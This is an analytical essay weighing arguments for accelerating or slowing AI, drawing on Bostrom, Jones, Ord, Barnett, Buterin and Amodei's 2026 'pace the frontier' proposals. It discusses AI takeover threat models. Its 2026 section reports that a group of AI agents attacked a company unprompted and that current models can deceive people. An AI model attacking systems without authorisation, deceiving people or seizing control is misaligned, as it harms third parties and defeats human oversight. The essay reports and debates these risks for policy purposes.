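Many people alive today care about what happens after their death. Bostrom considers a grandmother who would accept a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, and young people who might want an earlier one because they love their grandparents. He thinks these wishes may roughly cancel out. But that covers only living relatives. Parents may also hope for grandchildren not yet born, or want humanity to continue, and no wish for an earlier launch offsets these.

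Even modest concern for the future can change the answer a great deal. If people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for later generations, they could wait about 20 years in the original example instead of nine and a half. The risk at launch would then fall from 19% to about 7%, and their life expectancy would still be more than 800 years.

Haggstrom accuses Bostrom of setting up a motte-and-bailey, which means advancing a bold claim but retreating to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim would be that humanity should hurry, and the modest one that hurrying would be best if only existing people counted. Bostrom answered similar criticism by saying that he doesn't consider the person-affecting view correct on its own, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible ethics. He had written several papers from the impersonal view, including "Astronomical Waste" in 2003, and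 he thinks philosophers should be free to work out the consequences of a view they don't fully hold.

That is a fair defence of the calculation but a weaker one of the surgery analogy, which Bostrom calls "the appropriate analogy" without adding that it is appropriate only if future generations don't count. He has also argued that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on future ones. But people can care less about future generations than about themselves and still care very much whether future generations exist.

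### Wealth or longer life?

In Bostrom's model, huge risks are worth taking only because superintelligence extends life. If it only made people richer, they should accept much less danger, as Charles Jones shows in the working paper *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), later published in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024).

In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a 1% risk of human extinction. Jones admits that he made up the risk figure. People should keep using the AI until

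v = g / δ

Here g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk, and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States v is about 6, because people value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year. If g is 10% and δ is 1%, people should stop once they are rich enough for v to reach 10.

How long that takes depends on γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses value. If γ is 1, v rises so slowly that people should use the AI for 40 years. They would become 55 times richer but face a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is 5, which is below today's v, so they should not use the AI at all.

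When γ is 2, well-being today is 6 on Jones's scale and the highest possible level is 7, so it would be irrational to accept more than a one-in-seven chance of extinction, even for infinite wealth.

Jones finds that large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality. Extra wealth matters less and less to someone who is already comfortable, but an extra decade of healthy life may be worth nearly as much as the last one. If AI doubled a person's remaining life from 40 years to 80 and left their income unchanged, it would raise their life expectancy at any extinction risk below 50%. Bostrom and Jones can both be right, since Bostrom assumes the lower mortality that Jones treats as an exception.

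Growiec and Prettner also leave longer life out of their calculations. In their main example, AI raises economic growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, and people discount the future by 3%. A benevolent planner would accept a 45% risk of immediate extinction if γ is 1, but only 0.28% if γ is 1.5 and about 0.001% if it is 2. (Their text gives the middle figure as 0.0028%, but their table has 0.0028, which is 0.28%.) Like Trammell and Aschenbrenner, they consider values of γ above 1 more realistic.

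Their answers are much stricter than Jones's partly because they measure well-being differently. At a γ of 1.5, their figures imply that people already have more than 99% of the maximum well-being that consumption could give them, so growth can add almost nothing. This seems too pessimistic about what money can still do in a world where many people are poor. With Jones's scale, the tolerable risk is low but not negligible.

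The 3% discount rate also means that, at a γ of 1.5, Growiec and Prettner's planner would accept certain extinction as long as it was at least 196 years away. Anyone who cares about people two centuries from now will find that much too permissive.

In Jones's model, people can only use the AI or stop. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extends the model to include pauses during which AI becomes safer. He corrected an error in his code in August 2025, and in the new results a pause is the best choice under some assumptions.

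Jones himself now argues that even people who care only about themselves should want more spending on AI safety. His lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025), list a new paper on the subject called "How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?" His earlier figures suggest why. If an American values their own life at about $10 million, removing a one-in-a-thousand risk of death is worth $10,000 to them, or a quarter of a year's consumption. Growiec and Prettner also conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety, even when people are willing to take large risks for growth.

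### Cures without superintelligence

If longer life is the main reason to hurry, it matters whether people could get it some other way. Suppose ordinary medicine cured ageing first and cut everyone's death rate to 0.07% a year. The death rate before launch (m0) would then equal the rate after it (m1), and under Bostrom's formula anyone who cared only about length of life should wait until the AI risk had disappeared. People who also discounted the future by 3% and expected life after the launch to be twice as good would still launch eventually, but in the example they would wait about 14.5 years instead of 6.7.

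Bostrom calculates that if people knew medicine would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years to launch superintelligence with about the same risk of dying first as they now face in less than ten years.

Critics complained that Bostrom treats this as a variation on his model and never estimates how likely it is. He replied that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make a longer wait worthwhile, but that it has been slow so far. He also hopes that AI well short of superintelligence might speed it up. If so, that is a reason to develop medical AI quickly, even for someone who wants to delay superintelligence.

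Bostrom's model assumes that the death rate drops as soon as superintelligence arrives, although he expects medicines discovered by AI just short of AGI to take years to pass clinical trials and reach the whole world. If superintelligence's cures took 15 years to reach people, someone with a life expectancy of 10 years would have only about a 22% chance of living long enough to benefit, even if the launch happened today and went well.

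## The case that arriving safely matters more than arriving soon

Bostrom's 2026 calculation counts only people alive today and often favours haste. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) instead counts everyone who might ever live and concludes that safety matters far more than speed.

### The price of a second

Bostrom started with an estimate that seems to support haste. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains roughly 10^13 stars. He supposed that an advanced civilisation could use each star to power 10^42 computer operations per second, and that simulating a human brain takes about 10^17. The supercluster could then support 10^38 simulated people at once. If each of them lives for a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster means 10^38 fewer lives, or about 10^29 fewer for each second of delay.

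Bostrom also gave a more cautious figure for readers who doubt that a simulation can be a person. If each star supported ten billion biological humans, the supercluster would hold 10^23 people, and each second of delay would mean more than ten trillion fewer lives.

On these figures, reaching the stars one second sooner would do more good than almost any charity. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes only a tiny fraction of the time available, while extinction wastes all of it. If the supercluster stays habitable for a billion years, a year's delay loses a billionth of the total. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point adds a hundredth of the total, or ten million years of settlement. Bostrom concluded that such a cut is worth a delay of over ten million years. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk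 by more than one in 100 million.

This reasoning treats a happy life as equally valuable no matter when it happens or how many other happy lives there are. Someone who discounted future lives by 1% a year would accept only about one year of delay for the same cut in risk, because each year of waiting would take 1% off the value of everything to come. Most moral philosophers reject this kind of discounting.

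Bostrom's figure of ten million years also depends on waiting being safe. At the hazard rate of 0.1% a year in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, a civilisation would lose the whole percentage point in about ten years and would have practically no chance of lasting ten million. His calculation measures how much delay a gain in safety is worth, but not whether going slowly makes anyone safer, so an accelerationist who believes that delay is deadly can accept it and still want to hurry.

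### A year earlier, with and without a fixed end

Bostrom's estimate of the loss from delay depends on the stars burning out at the same rate whatever people do. In *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, Ord uses his curve of human progress to calculate the value of an advance, both when humanity's end date is fixed and when progress brings it forward. The area under the curve is the value of the whole future, where "value" can mean happiness, knowledge or anything else that people can assign to a date and add up.

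Imagine that humanity's whole future lasts five years, and that each year is worth 10 units more than the one before.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advance | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 150 |
| One-year advance, end date fixed | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 200 |
| One-year advance, end comes a year sooner | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 0 | 140 |

If the end date is fixed, advancing progress by a year replaces a year worth 10 with a year worth 60, a gain of 50. If the end also comes a year earlier, people lose the year worth 10 and gain nothing.

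Ord's general formulas need only three numbers. Write v₀ for the value of a year now, v₁ for the value of a year at the end, and d for the length of the advance in years. The change in total value is approximately

(v₁ − v₀) × d if the end date is fixed, and
−v₀ × d if the end moves forward with everything else.

The possible gain can be much larger than the possible loss. In the table, a one-in-six chance that the end date is fixed is enough for the advance to break even. But if life at the end were no better than life today, an advance would gain nothing even if the end date were fixed. And if the present year were bad on balance, perhaps because of the suffering of farmed animals, skipping it would be an improvement whether or not the end date is fixed.

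The essay *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* uses this difference to defend speed. A civilisation that destroys itself was probably confined to one planet and badly governed, so its future was probably worth less. Most of the value therefore lies in futures that only an outside event can end, where faster progress helps. According to the essay, this argument fails if self-destruction is likely enough, for example if it is 15 times as likely as an outside event ending civilisation but the futures lost to outside events are only 10 times as valuable. Faster progress could also make self-destruction more likely.

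If the future could be so good that reaching it a year sooner is worth a gamble, reaching it at all matters even more. Ord compares the two for a future of a million years, about as long as a typical species lasts. If civilisation spends most of that time at a high, steady level, a one-year advance is worth about as much as improving the chance of survival by one part in a million. He thinks the improvement in survival looks much easier to achieve, since advancing all progress by a year might take as much work as everyone alive does in a year. Raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% would multiply the expected value of the future by 81/80, or 1.0125, which would be worth as much as an advance of 12,500 years.

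The case for speed is much stronger if value grows exponentially until the end. If value grows 2% a year and the end date is fixed, a one-year advance makes every later year 2% better, which is more than the 1.25% gain from the cut in risk. But after 10,000 years of such growth, a single year would have to be worth 10^86 times as much as a year today. Ord doubts that value can keep growing exponentially for that long. A civilisation spreading through space might gain resources in proportion to the cube of time, which is far slower than exponential growth.

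He also considers a permanent speed-up, with humanity achieving in 100 years what would have taken 101. If humanity's end also comes sooner, people go through the same stages but spend about 1% less time at each, so the future loses about 1% of its value. If the date of the end is fixed, humanity gains only if the final years are better than average. Perhaps few inventions speed up history permanently. Farming began independently in at least five parts of the world, so its first inventors probably only made it arrive earlier.

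### The gap in the usual argument

The usual case for faster progress is that, historically, progress has made people's lives longer, freer and richer. In a 2024 essay for Forethought, Ord accepts this but objects that the historical record cannot show whether progress is also bringing humanity's end closer. Economists rarely notice this problem because they often assume that progress goes on forever. In such a model, each year can take its improvements from the next without any year ever being left short, which reminds Ord of a Ponzi scheme. Discounting the future also hides the problem, but then the case for speed rests on impatience, because it favours people today over whoever lives last.

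Ord, who describes himself as a natural optimist, would welcome an argument that closed the gap. If nobody finds one, he suggests trying to change the direction of progress instead of its pace. That could mean advancing moral and institutional progress ahead of technology, or even delaying some technology. He also points out, uncomfortably for enthusiasts, that if advancing everything together does harm but advancing some parts does good, then advancing the remaining parts must do more harm than advancing everything together.

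Trammell and Aschenbrenner view speed more favourably than Ord because their main model deals with state risk, whereas the moving end date in Ord's model is a transition risk. Ord allows for state risk too. He notes in his chapter that an advance could be good even with a moving end if it skipped some of the risk. At a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, skipping one year removes a 0.1% chance of losing the whole future but loses one year of life as it is now. That is worthwhile if the rest of the future is worth more than 1,000 years like the present one. For a million-year future at today's quality, the benefit is equivalent to about 1,000 years and the loss is one year. The huge value of the future can therefore be a reason for speed or for caution, depending on whether hurrying removes more risk than it adds. Ord thinks that there is little natural risk left for progress to remove, and that progress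 has been adding larger risks.

### The case for a halt

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) say they believe that if anyone builds superintelligence soon, people will almost certainly lose control of it and die. Their argument against building it doesn't depend on a billion-year future. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes loss of control as the "default outcome" in their argument. If they are right, rushing ahead brings none of the promised benefits, because the AI kills the sick people it was supposed to cure. Even in Bostrom's calculation for existing people, never launching is better than launching now if the risk is above 97%.

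They therefore want an immediate halt. According to The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn as they call for global AI shutdown*, Yudkowsky told The New York Times he would consider the book a success only if it helped bring about an effective treaty to shut AI down.

For people who are dying now, Yudkowsky and Soares recommend gene therapy, cancer vaccines and AI built for narrow medical tasks. They also suggest preserving the brains of people who die, in the hope that later medicine can revive them. They think these together offer better odds than a rogue superintelligence. That may well be true if a rogue superintelligence is nearly certain to kill everyone, but nobody has revived a preserved human brain.

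A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls their thesis unproven. The thesis depends on how hard it is to make AI pursue the goals people intend, whether an AI with other goals could overthrow humanity, and what happens before anyone builds a superhuman system. A halt is clearly right if disaster is nearly certain, but if the risk is 5%, the possible benefits matter again, and so does whether Bostrom's enormous numbers belong in the calculation.

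### Would an AI takeover waste the stars?

Longtermists hold that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) argues that an AI killing everyone would be a disaster for eight billion people but would not carry the moral weight of 10^23 lost lives. An asteroid big enough to wipe out complex life would leave nobody to settle the galaxy, whereas the AI would presumably survive and might build a civilisation and spread to the stars itself. Barnett calls this a catastrophe of replacement.

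This reading of Bostrom is too narrow. *Astronomical Waste* defines an existential risk as one that would either annihilate intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Machines that settled every star but did nothing worthwhile would curtail that potential about as much as an asteroid that caused extinction. Barnett's argument therefore depends on machine successors having valuable lives, and he thinks doubts about machine consciousness rest on confusion.

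AI might also not outlast us. Toby Tremlett, commenting on the essay, pointed out that someone could misuse AI to make a biological weapon before AI could keep itself running. If everyone died, the power plants would fail and the AI would shut down. He considers this unlikely, but it would be as final as an asteroid strike, and Bostrom's argument would apply to it in full. Another commenter, Dylan Richardson, doubted that AI systems would necessarily build a civilisation, since their minds might be much stranger than ours.

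If we set aside the far future, as Barnett proposes, we have to weigh the people AI might kill against the people it might save. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point. Counting deaths supports both judgements. In a population of eight billion, one percentage point of extinction risk equals 80 million expected deaths. About 62 million people die each year, so if AI could prevent all those deaths, a one-point cut in risk would be worth a delay of about 16 months. In Bostrom's 2003 calculation, the same cut was worth a delay of more than ten million years.

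Barnett estimates that a ten-year delay would cause nearly a billion deaths. That seems too high, since about 620 million people would die in a decade at the present rate, and AI would not save them all. In the comments, Charlie Guthmann estimated that AGI built in 2030 would not have a large effect on medicine until the early 2040s because drug development is slow. He also objected to Barnett calling the long-term harms unknowable while treating the benefits as guaranteed. Even if drug development is slow, however, postponing AI by ten years could still postpone its cures by about ten years.

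Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that medical AI could save many of these people without the danger. A commenter made a similar suggestion, citing the protein-prediction system AlphaFold, and Barnett answered that cures depend on much more than biological research. Spending more on medical research in 1925 would not have put MRI scanners in hospitals, because the scanners needed other industries, including large-scale production of liquid helium. He expects AI that can do almost any job to help medicine far more than AlphaFold does, and he thinks the same abilities make it dangerous.

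Barnett also argues that AI powerful enough to destroy humanity could "just as easily" cure ageing. A commenter named Aaron objected that curing ageing is a specific goal, while almost any goal pursued on a large enough scale could destroy humanity as a side effect. People would have to direct that power very precisely to get the cure.

### Would preventing a takeover last?

In his strongest argument, Barnett grants, for the sake of discussion, that a world run by AI would be worth much less than one run by people. Even then, he says, preventing a takeover now might only postpone it. If people kept control for another 1,000 years and then lost it anyway, they would have changed a millionth of a billion-year future. To claim that delay has an astronomical benefit, its defenders must show that it changes the far future permanently.

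Ord applies a similar test to every proposal for improving the future. A benefit counts as permanent only if it would not have come about later anyway. He thinks preventing extinction passes more easily than most proposals, because nobody can reverse an extinction. It is less clear whether preventing an AI takeover passes. The takeover might be irreversible, but people who avoided one would still have to avoid later ones.

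The commenter Denkenberger replied that even a tiny chance of lasting success is enough. Suppose preventing a takeover now gives people a one-in-a-billion chance of keeping control for good. With Bostrom's cautious figure of 10^23 people, that chance is worth 10^14 lives, more than 10,000 times the present population. For his argument to hold, Barnett would have to be almost completely certain that humanity will eventually lose control.

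The reply succeeds against anyone who accepts the arithmetic, but the arithmetic depends little on evidence. Nobody can tell a one-in-a-billion chance from one in a billion billion, and the smaller chance would make the benefit too small to matter. Anyone who expects machines to create a slightly better future could use the same multiplication to argue for a machine takeover. Barnett points out that people don't decide housing policy or whether to go to war by estimating effects over a billion years, because nobody can predict them. Denkenberger's numbers are least convincing when the chance of a lasting effect is very small. If careful work now had even a 1% chance of keeping people safely in charge for good, the case for caution would not need such tiny probabilities.

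The case for delay also depends on delay making AI safer, which Barnett doubts it would. He argues that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safe because people used them widely, found out what went wrong and fixed it. In January 2026 he thought AI was following the same pattern, since newer models were better at doing what users wanted, and he saw no evidence that they were only pretending to behave. He also knows of no case in which a general policy of caution towards a great change clearly proved right, and he doubts that Britain should have industrialised more slowly.

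Like Beff's case for trial and error, this argument covers only failures that people survive. If a technology killed everyone, no one would be left to record that caution had been wise. But Barnett's point about learning still applies to most of AI's faults, which people can survive and correct. Another commenter, titotal, agreed that people adapt to a technology as it spreads, but said that adapting is harder when the technology changes very quickly, and asked how fast Barnett thought AI should go. If safety comes from finding faults in one version and fixing them in the next, developers need enough time between versions to do so.

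## Steering instead of speeding or stopping

Society has options besides going ahead with AI, as Barnett wants, and stopping it, as Yudkowsky and Soares want. It could let technology grow more slowly, pause for a limited time, or advance some fields quickly and others slowly. The slogan "accelerate or die" omits these options, so it works as an argument only if an accelerationist can show why each of them fails.

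| Option | State risk | Transition risk | What an accelerationist must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower growth that continues | Usually rises, because people spend longer at each dangerous level | Stays the same, or falls if people prepare better for each invention | Slow growth fades into stagnation, or the longer exposure costs more than the preparation saves |
| A temporary pause | Rises by the risk of the extra years | Falls if people use the time well, but may rise if technology leaps ahead afterwards | People would waste the time, or the pause would never end |
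| Speed in some fields only | Falls if protective technology comes first | Falls if dangerous inventions arrive in a better protected world | Nobody can tell protective technology from dangerous technology, or hold one back while advancing the other |

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, slower growth is harmful but still leaves civilisation some chance of lasting for ever, so rejecting slower growth as an option requires evidence that growth would dwindle to nothing.

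The harm from a pause is easier to calculate. At a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, a two-year pause reduces humanity's chance of survival by about 0.2%. If the paused technology carries a 10% risk of extinction, the pause makes survival more likely if it lowers that risk below about 9.8%. The harm is greater for someone who counts only people alive now, because about 124 million people die in two years. If the technology could have saved them all, the pause has to lower the risk to about 8.5%. An accelerationist may doubt that two years of safety research would achieve that much, but that doubt about research doesn't make stagnation the only alternative to speed. Even Bostrom, who often favours haste, recommends a short pause before deployment.

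### Differential technological development

Bostrom named the selective approach "differential technological development" in a 2002 paper on human extinction. Nielsen (2024) quotes Bostrom's passage on it in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* and criticises it almost line by line.

Bostrom wrote that if a technology is feasible and could make a lot of money, it is probably impossible to prevent. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but a single breach of a ban on tiny robots that copy themselves in the wild could be fatal. He thought people had more influence over how fast each technology develops, and perhaps over the order in which technologies arrive. He therefore argued that they should try to slow the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies.

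In biology, this means promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors that detect pathogens, while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. Bostrom considered a development neutral for security if it helps attackers and defenders equally, though it may be valuable for other reasons.

An invented example shows why the order in which technologies arrive matters. Suppose a cheap tool for designing pathogens arrives in year 10, and a system that can produce a vaccine within days arrives in year 20. If each year between them carries a 0.5% risk of a pandemic that ends civilisation, the total risk over the gap is about 5%. Doubling the speed of all research shortens the gap to five years and halves the risk. Bringing only the vaccine system forward by ten years, or delaying only the design tool by ten years, removes the gap. But general acceleration has the advantage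 that nobody needs to know in advance which technology is dangerous.

Nielsen thinks Bostrom gave up on bans too easily. House locks won't stop a determined burglar, but they are still worth having. He suspects that public opposition has prevented or greatly delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them too expensive to develop, without any law against them. He leaves open whether that was good for humanity. He also points to ASML, a company with a near monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips. Since 2018, the United States has pressed ASML to restrict sales to China, and Nielsen estimates that rivals might need well over a decade to catch up.

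### When markets make technology safer

Markets sometimes favour safer technology on their own. The first commercial jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, had three crashes in its first year and never really recovered. Other manufacturers quickly learned to build much safer aircraft. Nielsen calls this a safety loop, and he thinks it works best when a product's dangers are obvious and affect the customer immediately.

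Refrigerators show how the loop can fail. Early models used ammonia, which could poison people if it leaked, so manufacturers switched to chemicals called CFCs. These were much safer in the kitchen, but they damaged the ozone layer. Customers couldn't notice their own share of that damage, and it took an international treaty, the Montreal Protocol, to deal with it.

Nielsen expects markets to do badly when harm falls on third parties, takes a long time to appear, or is hard to measure. A small risk of extinction has all three features. If a product raised that risk by one in a million, it would cause 8,000 expected deaths in a population of eight billion, yet its customers would have no reason to complain. A tax on dangerous activities could correct this in principle, but someone would have to measure the danger to set the tax.

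Economic growth has been slower since about 1970, and Nielsen suggests this may be partly because society began to demand more safety after its experience with asbestos, leaded petrol and CFCs. If so, some of what accelerationists call stagnation is a consequence of steering technology. He doesn't think society has found the best institutions for doing this, and he considers both "accelerate" and "safety" naive when people use them as opposing slogans.

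### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin published *My techno-optimism*, his alternative to e/acc, in November 2023, a month after Andreessen's manifesto. Buterin (2023) contrasts three views of where humanity stands. Opponents of technology see safety behind us and dystopia ahead, while accelerationists see danger behind and utopia ahead. Buterin sees danger behind and several paths ahead, some good and some bad.

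He shares much of Andreessen's enthusiasm. Life expectancy rose so much over the last century that even the world wars look like brief interruptions, and he feels "very uneasy" about arguments for slowing progress. But he disagrees about why things improved. He argues that London's smog cleared, the ozone layer began to recover and solar panels became cheap because people recognised the problems and chose to work on them, not because of an automatic "techno-capital machine".

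The "d" in d/acc can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. Buterin names technologies in four fields:

- **Physical defence:** sturdy infrastructure, satellite internet, and tools for living without long supply chains. He expects broken supply chains to cause most of the deaths in a nuclear war.
- **Biological defence:** air filters, ultraviolet lamps, rapid tests, monitoring of wastewater for pathogens, and vaccines that local laboratories can make from published instructions.
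- **Computer security:** safer phones and operating systems, and zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove, for example, that they are a citizen of a country without revealing which citizen they are.
- **Defence against misinformation:** prediction markets, where people bet on future events, and Community Notes, a feature of the social network X that displays corrections approved by users with different political views.

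Buterin favours defensive technology partly for political reasons. He thinks Switzerland could keep its very decentralised government partly because its mountains make it hard to invade. Where attack is easy, people need a strong ruler to protect them. Technology can provide similar protection. If people can get a vaccine quickly, for instance, governments have less reason to restrict their movements during an epidemic.

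He favours decentralisation because he thinks AI could make tyranny much more stable. Past dictators couldn't watch everyone, and they needed soldiers who were willing to obey. With AI to interpret surveillance and robots to fight, a handful of people might control a country permanently. He therefore distrusts any plan to save the world that relies on giving a small group extreme power and trusting them to use it well.

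*Vitalik's new article* (Buterin, 2025), a translation of his essay "d/acc: one year later", describes an imaginary epidemic in 2042. Pocket devices detect the virus in the air, filters remove much of it from buildings, and people who test positive stay at home. The effects of such measures multiply. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If filters halve that number and masks and isolation halve it again, each infects only 0.75 others, and the epidemic shrinks.

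Most of Buterin's evidence, however, concerns problems that people fixed after years of damage. Like Barnett's examples of aeroplanes and lifts, it is little help in judging a technology whose first serious failure could kill everyone. Buterin treats AI as a special case for this reason.

### How Buterin revised the proposal

AI safety researchers told Buterin that d/acc would be a good plan if there were fifty years to carry it out. But they said general AI might be three years away and superintelligence another three, so speeding up good technologies would not be enough. In his 2025 essay, Buterin accepted that he had said too little about slowing dangerous technologies, and he considered two measures.

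The milder measure is legal liability. People who use AI would have to pay for the harm they cause with it, which would give them a reason to prefer AI that stays under their control. Since an ordinary user could not pay for the damage from a catastrophe, companies that build AI or offer it to the public might have to share the liability. Buterin also suggests holding equipment owners responsible if an AI hacks their equipment and uses it to do harm. Power companies and laboratories would then have a strong reason to improve their security.

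For more drastic cases, he proposed "a global 'soft pause' button on industrial-scale hardware", as quoted by Bitcoinist. Large AI chips would stop working unless they received approval each week from three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The approval would cover either every chip in the world or none, so no government could exempt its own army. In an emergency, the three bodies could cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Laptops and other consumer devices would be unaffected.

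Buterin considers both measures temporary. He expects that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do today, so people would have to use the pause to build defences. He still opposes a general slowdown, because whoever cheats most successfully would get ahead.

His view has not moved towards e/acc since then. In February 2026, Coinspeaker quoted him as preferring a "positive direction" to "undifferentiated acceleration". Two months later he debated Guillaume Verdon about whether anyone can or should steer AI, on *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), a podcast from Andreessen's firm, a16z.

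### Which technologies are defensive?

Steering requires people to agree on which technologies protect them, which is often difficult. A shield against nuclear missiles could encourage war, even though it sounds purely defensive. A country that no longer fears retaliation may be more willing to strike first, and its rival may be tempted to attack before the shield is ready. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who withholds it from the other side, though Nielsen still thinks vaccines clearly do more good than harm. He has heard well-informed people disagree about brain implants, with some calling them "obviously" defensive and others "obviously" offensive.

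Bostrom's own list shows how much such judgements can change. In 2002 he recommended developing surveillance vigorously because it would help governments enforce safety rules, whereas Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default. Bostrom also recommended getting superintelligence early, since it could help people defend themselves against dangerous nanotechnology. Nielsen objects that superintelligence would make things worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. He suspects that few people today would describe work on it as differential technological development. Yet he has come to think that protective research might need superintelligence, which unsettles him.

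The mathematician John von Neumann thought the problem had no general solution. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes his 1955 essay "Can We Survive Technology?", where he wrote that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs". He also warned that most first guesses about a new technology's effects are wrong. Even Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew the navy's weapons well, was sure that the atomic bomb would never go off. Von Neumann trusted in a long series of small, correct decisions.

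Buterin replies that a principle can be useful even when its edges are unclear. People disagree about whether taxes reduce freedom, but they don't conclude that freedom is meaningless. His argument is convincing for air filters and fire-resistant buildings, which are of little use to an attacker, but less convincing for AI, because the same system may design both vaccines and pathogens. A policy of speeding up AI for defence and slowing it for attack therefore has to control how people use the system as well as when it arrives. Nielsen recommends that independent people with different backgrounds regularly review these judgements, perhaps using prediction markets.

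Some dangers may also have no defence. A "recipe for ruin", in Nielsen's phrase, is a cheap, simple procedure that would let a small group cause a worldwide catastrophe. Whether a procedure is that dangerous can depend on what people have already built, since a pathogen that would devastate one population may be harmless to another that is immune. In such cases, developing the defence first solves the problem. But if someone found an easy way to make a self-copying, destructive machine that nothing could stop, the only protection would be not discovering it in the first place. Differential development could still help by holding back research that leads to such discoveries.

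### Does restraint need a world government?

Restraining a dangerous technology everywhere might require a power with global reach. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom imagined an extreme form of such control, in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a device that films them continuously while computers check for dangerous activity. In a series of lectures in 2025, the investor Peter Thiel warned that people terrified of nuclear war or AI might hand power to a single world government in exchange for safety. He identified its ruler with the Antichrist of Christian tradition and thought the result could be as bad as the end of the world that people were trying to prevent.

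A person can take this fear seriously without sharing his theology. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord, who wants much more caution about technology, counts a "world in chains", a global tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow, as an existential catastrophe. A safety policy that lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point but raised the risk of permanent tyranny by two would increase total existential risk as Ord defines it.

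Paying for vaccines or filtering the air doesn't require a world government. The power needed to restrict a dangerous technology depends mainly on how easily people can make it. The most advanced AI now needs huge numbers of specialised chips from very few factories, so a handful of governments could limit it without watching ordinary people. If anyone could build a superintelligence on a laptop, a ban would require something close to the freedom tag. Thiel's warning therefore applies much more strongly to a permanent ban than to a pause of a year or two.

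Acceleration doesn't avoid the danger of tyranny either. If Buterin is right that AI could let a few people control a country permanently, the winner of an unrestricted race might be able to do so. Aschenbrenner has argued that the United States should race to a decisive lead in AI and then make China accept limits. Buterin thinks this combines the risks of a race with those of central control, and he would prefer the same limits for everyone.

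### The 2026 dispute over pace

In 2026 the argument about steering moved from essays into politics. An open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July. In September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), calling for AI companies to improve their models more slowly without halting training. His reasons were that AI had become much better at helping to build its successors and that a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July without anyone asking them to. He feared that a more capable group could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

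Amodei thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn far more from them. He now believes "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

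Amodei's plan has three steps. AI companies would first give outside evaluators the same access as employees, then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and finally governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei doesn't want a slowdown to let China overtake the United States and its allies, so he also supports restrictions on selling China advanced chips.

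Amodei's rivals were unusually supportive of his call for a slower AI race. Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the development of frontier AI and promised to admit outside evaluators to OpenAI, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Elon Musk also backed the call, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right but the details needed work.

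Governments were much less receptive. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China and preserve American dominance. Later in September, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. He and the leaders of six technology companies also signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) notes that the accord recommended steps similar to the outside evaluation he had proposed.

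In that second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei calls for laws. He still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first. But he wants companies to assess risks before training a new model, submit to outside testing and accept permanent evaluators. He also wants the government to be able to block models that are too dangerous. Once a company had trained a much more capable model, it would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future ones. The wait is meant to prevent a cycle in which AI builds better AI faster than people can study it. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

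### How much time would these measures buy?

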